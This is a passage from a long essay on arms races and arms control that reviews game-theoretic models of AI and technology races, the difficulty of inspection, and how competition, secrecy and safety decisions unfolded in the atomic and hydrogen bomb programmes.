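| Everyone's | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

A few values show how the parts interact.

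| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | No capabilities known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1/12 | 11/48 |

In these examples, more teams make the race more dangerous and less enmity makes it safer. More surprisingly, the race is safest in every row when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a result Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the race. With moderate enmity and µ = 1, public knowledge is safer, with a risk of 5/12 against 5/9 for private knowledge. With bitter enmity and µ = 4, public knowledge is almost three times as dangerous, with a risk of 23 percent against 8 percent. A race with private knowledge goes badly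 only if all the teams are weak, which is rare when µ is large, whereas with public knowledge two strong teams close together are enough for the race to go badly.

### Luck, laggards and safer technology

Armstrong and colleagues assume that even the smallest advantage decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck, which largely explains why they view public information more favorably. In their two-state model, "decisiveness" measures how reliably a lead in capability minus safety leads to victory. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and more than 99 percent when it is 50.

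States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, but they may cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close. When the race is highly decisive, so that luck matters little, the added danger from close races outweighs the safety gained when states are far apart. This also happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model when enmity is high. When luck matters more, a small cut in safety does little to improve a state's chances, and states that know they are closely matched become much more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust less. In an example with enmity of 0.9, knowing everyone's capabilities was more dangerous than knowing only one's own only when decisiveness exceeded about 6. In both models, states that know no one's capabilities, including their own, are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

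Openness between rivals is therefore more likely to help early in a research programme, when nobody knows which approach will work. It is more likely to hurt near the end, when the remaining steps are clear and a little more speed could decide the outcome.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn about a technology and can deploy it at any point. The most powerful version a state can build is the one it understands least, so a state that waits, or settles for a weaker version, runs less risk of a disaster that would harm both.

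A close race is sometimes the most dangerous kind, but a wider gap can be more dangerous when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a decent chance of working. The laggard may then take the greatest risks. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. The leader may also hurry, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If such a laggard catches up, the danger falls because it can reach the same performance more safely. A laggard with no real chance of winning tends to give up, so the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.

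Making a technology safer can also backfire. In one example from the model, with enmity of 0.3, each use of the most powerful version carries some risk of disaster. When this risk is above about 20 percent, the two states can settle into a pattern in which both wait while one is behind. Below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Engineers who reduced the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Reducing it further would make a disaster less likely, since the states would already be taking the risk. Lower enmity never increases the danger in this model.

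Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, warned in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that superiority over rivals is not the same as security, because complex new technologies bring accidents and unforeseen effects. Citing Danzig, Stafford and colleagues note that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, when the US military was rapidly adopting new aircraft. Because the country was at war, the figure is better evidence of the dangers of haste than of the effects of peacetime rivalry.

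### What the models take for granted

These results are deductions about what calculating rivals would do if there were a large prize for the winner, a disaster that harmed everyone and a trade-off between speed and safety. They don't establish whether a real race has these features. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical illustrations, but only one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, which is too few to test a theory.

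Some of the models' assumptions may make races look more dangerous than they are. In the main RAND model, exactly one country is certain to develop AGI first, and speed always adds risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a latecomer might benefit from the leader's work, or that an accident might provoke a public backlash and slow the country that hurried. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) disputes that the race has a finish line and instead predicts a long competition to spread AI through the economy.

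Other assumptions leave out dangers. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a shared disaster to a rival's victory. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker and assume that rivals weigh the same disaster in the same way. Real states contain armed services, companies and politicians who may gain from a race even if the country as a whole does not.

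### Why inspection is so difficult

States in a stag hunt could hold back together if each could check what the other was doing. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they seldom do because inspectors would learn too much. Someone who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. On their account, this is why states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time, even though doing so could dispel the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why arms control is rare.

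An agreement must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learns to attack or arm. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states cannot reach an agreement that would leave both better off. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible without this trade-off, however tempting it was to cheat, because perfect monitoring would not harm the inspected state.

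Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest example. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the presidential palaces where he lived. The United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

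Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. Cold War agreements likewise came mainly where satellites could verify compliance. The agreement on intermediate-range missiles came after negotiators found a way to inspect a factory without revealing the design of the missiles that remained legal.

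The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The states also had other reasons to arm, so the trade-off does not explain all of that spending. The evidence is strongest where officials privately gave fear of exposure as their reason, as they did in Baghdad and London.

Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 military technologies into four groups by two features of dual use: how recognisable the military version is and how many other uses the technology has. A military version is easier to recognise if it looks different from the civilian one, if states develop and deploy it separately, and if converting civilian equipment takes a long time.

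| | Few other uses | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

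Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone" because detecting violations and protecting secrets are both hard there. Their data set covers every major kind of modern weapon, so the pattern is broad, but they relied on their own judgment to classify each technology. They also leave aside political causes. For example, states may have refused to limit cyber weapons because they found the weapons useful, whether or not anyone could have verified a ban.

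Most AI has the features of the dead zone. There is also a further difficulty, according to War on the Rocks. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable, and a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) rates AI, on most of eight dimensions, as harder to coordinate on than weapons that states have successfully controlled, though these ratings are one author's judgement.

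New technology may ease or worsen the trade-off between transparency and security. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines small satellites, drones, AI and digital manufacturing, and warns that monitoring which makes espionage more effective increases transparency but greatly weakens security. Politics can also change the prospects for agreement. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as when its leader changes, can make arms control possible between enemies.

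### The race argument and when it fails

The race argument is the claim that a state must build a technology because its rival will build it anyway. A British army memorandum of 1903, quoted by Jervis, applies it to railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain an advantage if it alone built a railway, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and both countries would have spent money. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, and did not discuss the possibility that neither country would.

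This omission matters whenever the rival's decision depends on one's own, because preparing for a race can start one. The argument is much stronger if the rival has already committed, but even then it can fail. One example comes from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams that do not know their capabilities, enmity of 0.5 and µ of 0.2. If both race, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.15. If one withdraws, the other has nobody to beat and can choose complete safety. The team that withdrew then gets 0.5, so it does better by losing to a careful rival than by joining a reckless race. With enmity of 1, withdrawing no longer has this advantage, because losing is as bad as a disaster.

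In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, objected to the race argument. She argued that if advanced AI would probably destroy everyone, including whoever built it, a state has no reason to build it first. She also pointed to valuable technologies that people have held back from, such as human cloning, as a reason to doubt that competition always prevents restraint.

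*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that credits Grace with the point, calculates how likely a disaster must be for the race to become a stag hunt. It assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and that whoever builds the technology has the same chance of losing control of it. If a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster must exceed 1/(1 + k), which is 50 percent if k is 1 but only 10 percent if k is 9. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the post, had claimed that restraint makes sense only if the chance is "well north of 50%".

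The post overturns that claim, but a stag hunt still requires trust. With k at 9 and a 10 percent chance of disaster, holding back would be as good as building only if a state were certain that its rival would hold back too. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, the state would need to think its rival's restraint only about 44 percent likely. A state close to the threshold could therefore sincerely prefer a joint pause and still race because of a small doubt. Someone who thinks victory is worth almost any risk would remain in a prisoner's dilemma, and how much victory is worth can't be settled by calculation.

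### Exaggerated threats and the people who gain from them

Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also drive a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Washington learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only 4, compared with 40 American ones. Soviet leaders had encouraged the mistake by boasting, hoping the United States would back down, but it built missiles faster instead.

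Threat inflation, or overstating a rival's capability or intentions, can also serve domestic interests. The political scientist Jack Snyder argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that the groups which profit from expansion and military spending tend to be small and well organised, while the taxpayers who bear the cost are many and scattered. These groups trade support so that each gets the programme it most wants. To justify the resulting policies, they exaggerate foreign threats, and the next generation of leaders may come to believe the exaggerations. Jervis likewise expected cooperation to be especially hard where a military-industrial complex gives states reasons to want weapons for their own sake.

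If Snyder is right, a race may continue after the rival has dropped out, and better intelligence alone won't stop it. But domestic lobbies need a plausible enemy, and the other side's secrecy makes their claims hard to disprove. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that hawks can block agreements mainly because governments refuse the intrusive inspections that would satisfy the hawks.

Beliefs about the technology matter as much as beliefs about the rival. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the US government after the hypothetical arrival of AGI. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Predd, Chessen and Smith report that participants who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

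In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition selects for powerful technologies over the long run, even if leaders are wrong or reluctant. States that adopt these technologies prosper or conquer, and other states imitate them or lose ground, so the technologies spread whether or not people would have chosen them.

This kind of selection takes time, and it works only if states that fall behind suffer serious losses. It was harsh when a state that fell behind in gunpowder weapons could lose its territory, but it is weaker among nuclear powers, which can fall behind in many technologies without fear of conquest. It also leaves room for states to postpone a technology or make it safer. Dafoe's mechanism explains why a state would rarely forgo a decisive weapon on its own for long. It gives much less reason to think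 that rivals cannot hold back together, because a limit that binds all of them removes the advantage that selection favors.

### How one state could reassure another

Fear of what the winner will do helps drive a race. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this "restraint", although the United States would still build the technology. Such a promise could still make a race safer by lowering enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two teams know each other's capabilities and µ is 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 67 percent to 42 percent.

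The United States would make the promise now but have to keep it after becoming far more powerful, and its leaders or their aims might change in the meantime. These problems undermine most of the usual ways states show good faith. Spending a large sum would not prove peaceful intentions, because an aggressive state would gladly spend as much to avoid an attack while it prepared to dominate. A public pledge puts the country's reputation at stake, but a state that could dominate all others might not care about that.

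Patell and Guest are more hopeful about arrangements that make breaking a promise expensive. The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, though the sum would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination. A stronger option is to make the threatening act impossible, for example with AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and a rival would also have to be sure that no secret or future system lacked the safeguard.

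If a rival were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and would want to use it, these measures would probably fail. Patell and Guest think real rivals will be much less certain. Rivals may doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would want to destroy them. Several imperfect measures together might then keep a rival from starting a preventive war, and they would need to last only until the rival caught up.

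No government has tried this with powerful AI, so the case rests on theory and older kinds of diplomacy. The most convincing measures also face the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. To prove that its AI systems could not be turned against a rival, the United States might have to show how it builds them, and the rival could use that knowledge to build its own.

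## The atomic bomb, 1939–1946

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists named fission. If each split nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, it would start a chain reaction, and a large enough piece of the right material would explode. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933. He feared what Nazi Germany might do with the idea, so he gave his patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret.

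### The attempt at secrecy

Szilard was living in New York when news of fission arrived in January 1939. He expected Enrico Fermi, also in New York, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, to think of a chain reaction too, and he meant to ask both to keep quiet. A bad cold delayed him, and by the time he recovered, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer, in California, had already had the idea (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

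In March, Szilard and Edward Teller met Fermi to decide whether to publish the American results. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision to withhold them. Joliot-Curie's group refused Szilard's request to do the same and published articles in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. The second reported that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a nuclear project immediately afterwards.

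The embargo failed partly because Fermi and Joliot-Curie wanted credit for their discoveries and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected to scientific secrecy on principle. It also required everyone who had the result to agree, so one refusal was enough to end it. Rivalry between states had little to do with the failure.

Szilard had more success in 1940. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a finding that graphite was suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, and another physicist, Louis Turner, to delay an article on how to make the element now called plutonium. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water, from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists published a correct measurement of graphite in a prominent American journal that year, and the Germans apparently missed it, so they might have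 missed Fermi's as well. The silence also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed that well-known names had disappeared from the journals and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. Katja Grace, whose study of Szilard Hatz summarises, judged his success limited or ambiguous at best.

Szilard wanted to slow Germany down, but he did not ask his own side to forgo the bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible.

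### A race against Germany

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, argued for racing Germany to the atomic bomb in a secret memorandum of 1940. They wrote that no shelter would protect a population against a German bomb, and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. They concluded that Britain should start work quickly, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. Frisch later explained that the idea of the bomb was fairly obvious and that German scientists had very probably had it too.

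The American programme began slowly. A government committee spent about $15 million in three years, and its chairman filed away an important British report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in 1941 to find out why nobody had replied, and his visit helped persuade the American government to act. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of what became the Manhattan Project.

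Ord puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. The programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and around 500,000 worked on it at some point. About 60 percent of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mainly to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion. The plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State received 20 percent, and the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, received 4 percent.

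Fear of Germany was greatest just as the Americans moved from research to production. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. According to Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and had started earlier. The warning also helped him get the faster programme he wanted, although Wellerstein thinks his fear was genuine.

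Compton was roughly right about what German scientists knew. In April 1942 they ran an experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But the German army gave up the project that year. German scientists had concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. Germany put its money into the V-2 rocket, which cost more than the Manhattan Project. From then on, what the Allies believed about the German project no longer matched what Germany was doing.

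| Date | What the Allies believed | What Germany was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–1941 | German physicists probably have the same idea and may be ahead | The war office studies fission, and physicists work out the idea of a plutonium bomb |
| Mid-1942 | German bombs might fall in 1943 | The army gives up the project, but small-scale reactor research continues |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German work is going nowhere; Groves is not convinced | There is no industrial effort to make bomb material |
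| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, describes the race to congressmen in the past tense | There is still no working reactor |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos intelligence mission, concludes that Germany has no bomb and will not have one soon | There is still no working reactor |
| Spring 1945 | Captured laboratories and scientists remove the remaining doubt | A last experiment comes close to a sustained chain reaction shortly before Allied troops arrive |

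The British reached their conclusion because they could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of large factories. In January 1944 Groves replied that he could not rely on such negative evidence while reports persisted that Germany had enough uranium. His caution was reasonable, because missing a real bomb would have been disastrous. But no intelligence service could have met his standard of proof before Germany surrendered. Wellerstein points out that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since he could use it to justify almost anything.

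American scientists also began studying radioactive poisons because they knew little about Germany's nuclear work. After Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942, some of them feared that Germany had built one years earlier and could poison Allied food with radioactive material. By mid-1943 they were working out which materials would make the best poison for the United States to use. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

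Better information would not always have encouraged restraint. Ord thinks that some American scientists would have left the project if they had known in 1942 that Germany was giving up. But if Germany had known how seriously the Americans were taking the bomb, it would very likely have expanded its own programme. Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that Heisenberg already worried about an American bomb.

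Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, treats the case as a warning in *Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), his study of the atomic scientists. Well-meaning experts with access to power helped start a race against a rival that was barely competing, and Belfield urges anyone in a similar position to check first whether they are really in a race. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. Ord defends the original decision, because a bomb in Hitler's hands alone was a serious danger that nobody could rule out. Both views are reasonable, but for different years. The scientists had no good way to check in 1940. British intelligence had checked by the end of 1943, but its findings did not change the pace of the work.

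### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944. He later wrote that he lost his reason for being there when it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb. Wellerstein describes him as the only scientist there who left when Germany was no longer the target, but adds that he may have had other reasons.

In a 1985 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled hearing Groves say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory after forty years, but if it is accurate,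 Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival while he was still unsure about the threat from Germany.

Even earlier, in June 1943, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they planned to use the bomb against Japan instead of Germany. The Allies had begun the work to deter a German bomb, but they finished it to attack Japan, which had no bomb and whose nuclear programme had only about a hundred researchers and very little uranium.

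By the time Goudsmit reported, most of the expensive work was also finished. Two-thirds of the money went on construction, and about half of the total was spent in 1944. Stopping would have saved relatively little and left the United States without a weapon it expected to have within months. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July and bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

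Some scientists proposed restraint in using the bomb, but their efforts did not change the outcome. A panel looked for a way to demonstrate the bomb without killing anyone but found none it considered suitable. Szilard organised a petition that asked the government to give Japan an informed chance to surrender first and to consider that using the bomb might start an arms race.

Competition with Germany explains why the United States started building the bomb so quickly. The programme was tiny before fear of Germany took hold in Washington, and without that fear the country would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. Competition with Germany does not explain the project's last year, when the war with Japan, the money already spent and the prospect of post-war rivalry were enough to keep the work going.

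### Whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere

Fear of Germany also put pressure on the project's most important safety decision. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the heat from this fusion might spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult Compton, who was on holiday there. Compton later wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, Compton's enmity would be below 1, because he thought a shared disaster would be worse than a German victory.

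The two men decided that the danger from Germany left them no choice but to continue the project while they tried to measure the risk, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere only if fusing nitrogen nuclei heated the air faster than the air lost energy through X-rays, which electrons in hot air give off. Hans Bethe, who led the theory group at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and considered ignition extremely unlikely. Secret experiments at the University of Notre Dame helped the scientists estimate the radiation losses. But nobody had measured how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Teller had to estimate it from their size.

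Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report in 1946, a year after the first test. They made pessimistic assumptions and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes their lowest figure, about 1.6, at just above 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees). A nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air to only a few million degrees, at which nitrogen hardly fuses, so the real margin was far larger. The report still called for more work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was poor. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates in the 1950s and confirmed that Teller had not underestimated the danger.

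According to a well-known story, Compton agreed to continue only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and Bethe rejected it, insisting that ignition was "simply impossible". Teller, however, wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the scientists had had to extrapolate further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, which gave him a reason to make it look safe by comparison.

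Ord gives the scientists credit for taking the question seriously but criticises how they settled it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people who did the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. Ord suggests the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against the test and another to repeat the analysis independently. Los Alamos later made a serious error in a similar calculation, and a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 exploded with three times the predicted force.

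The scientists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and their check shows that people in a race will sometimes examine a terrible risk. But the check needed only a few theorists, who could work while the factories were being built, and their answer required no delay. We don't know whether Compton would really have stopped the project if the calculation had been less reassuring.

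### The plan for international ownership

In 1944 Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb and bringing them in as partners, to prevent an arms race after the war. Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill distrusted the Soviets and dismissed the idea. Ord thinks that in hindsight the proposal had little downside, because Soviet spies were already stealing the secrets.

Interest in international control revived after Hiroshima. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, to prepare its position. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, led the committee's technical advisers, who included Oppenheimer. They finished what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March.

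The advisers faced the problem of dual use, because a country could mine uranium and run reactors for electricity, then divert the material to bombs. Inspectors would have to watch every national plant and guess what its owners intended. The advisers did not believe this would work, so they proposed that no country should run such plants. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and operate every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as research with small reactors.

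This arrangement would make cheating much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine outside the authority's control would break the rules, so inspectors who found one would not need to know what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state could gain a large advantage by seizing the ones on its territory. A state that did seize them would still need time to build bombs, and the advisers hoped this would give others a year or more to respond. They presented this warning as the main protection but did not specify how other states should use it.

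President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators, and insisted that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would simply ban atomic weapons.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
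|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous plants** | An international authority runs them | An international authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| **Existing bombs** | The United States gives them up at some stage as controls take effect | The United States disposes of them once controls and punishments are in place | States destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Violations** | Seizing a plant warns other states, which decide how to respond | Violators face punishment that no state can veto | States punish offenders under their own laws, and the veto remains |

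Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its uranium while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without a reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

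### Whether agreement was ever possible

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on a powerful weapon. Some researchers now cite this period as a precedent for AI. As Hatz summarises their account, support for the idea faded because of growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Hatz also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because its terms looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

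American behaviour supported that suspicion. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, and in August it passed a law that severely restricted the sharing of atomic information with other countries. Baruch's demand about the veto gave the Soviet Union another reason to refuse. The demand probably mattered less than the attention it received would suggest, since a great power that broke the agreement could resist punishment by force with or without a veto.

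The Soviet Union also had reasons to reject the original Acheson–Lilienthal scheme. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, an article from the late 1940s, describes the exclusion of foreign observers as one of the Soviet Union's most important strategic defences. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn too much. The veto protected the Soviet Union in the Security Council, where it was usually outnumbered. The article also notes that Gromyko was ready to discuss the veto within five days but not the substance of the plan, and infers that Soviet leaders had not studied the Acheson–Lilienthal report carefully. They presumably would have done so if they had hoped for a deal.

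Stalin had also expanded the Soviet bomb programme straight after Hiroshima, before anyone made him an offer. On this evidence, he would almost certainly have refused any plan that put foreign managers and inspectors on Soviet soil. A looser agreement, such as a limit on the number of bombs, might have had a better chance, but neither government tried to reach one.

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall builds on the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears to explain the failure of international control by how people understood the danger. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading people to treat something as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and many politicians saw the bomb as such a threat in 1946. But Rendall writes in a summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, that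 Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had organised their defences around nuclear weapons and could not easily give them up. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

This explanation is consistent with one based on competition. In the RAND model, rivals move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt only if the shared harm is large enough and both recognise it. Two leaders who saw the bomb mainly as a source of national power had little reason to prefer joint restraint, however clearly the scientists saw the danger.

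Rendall's second argument is about why nuclear weapons still exist. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars less frequent but far more destructive. The yearly risk may be low enough for each generation to accept, even though it adds up. A constant 0.5 percent yearly chance of nuclear war, for example, would reach 39 percent over a century and 92 percent over five centuries. People alive now get most of the benefit and leave much of the risk to their descendants. In surveys Rendall cites, many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war could well kill them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. This helps explain why later governments kept their arsenals. It explains less about 1946, when mutual deterrence did not yet exist because only one country had the bomb.

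## The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September. American scientists had expected a Soviet bomb four or five years after their own. The test came after four years and six weeks, but it still shocked most officials and politicians. James Webb, the second-ranking official in the State Department, told the cabinet that the country was now "in a straight race with the Russians".

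Some scientists and politicians wanted to answer with a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb uses an atomic explosion to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Its main fuel, deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is cheap, and designers can keep adding more, so the explosion has no fixed upper limit. American physicists had discussed the idea since 1942 and called the weapon the Super.

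Until the Soviet atomic test, hardly anyone was working on the hydrogen bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) cites Edward Teller's recollection that three senior physicists spent a combined eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949. Teller was the weapon's most persistent advocate, but on 23 August 1949 he put it last on a list of topics for a meeting at the Los Alamos laboratory. On 13 October, after the test, he called for an all-out effort and warned that America's situation would be "hopeless" if the Soviets demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first.

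### The advisers' case for restraint

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme. The committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, had nine members, most of them leading scientists. Eight members met in Washington at the end of October, and none supported one.

In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) supported other work on nuclear weapons. It asked for more material for atomic bombs and more work on battlefield versions. It also supported the "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to make its explosion more efficient. The committee rejected the Super even though it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years.

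They did doubt that it was good value. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy, roughly as the two-thirds power, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy devastates only about 100 times the area. Lee DuBridge, one of the members, calculated in December that each Super would use material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs, and that about 30 atomic bombs could do the same damage to any realistic target. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

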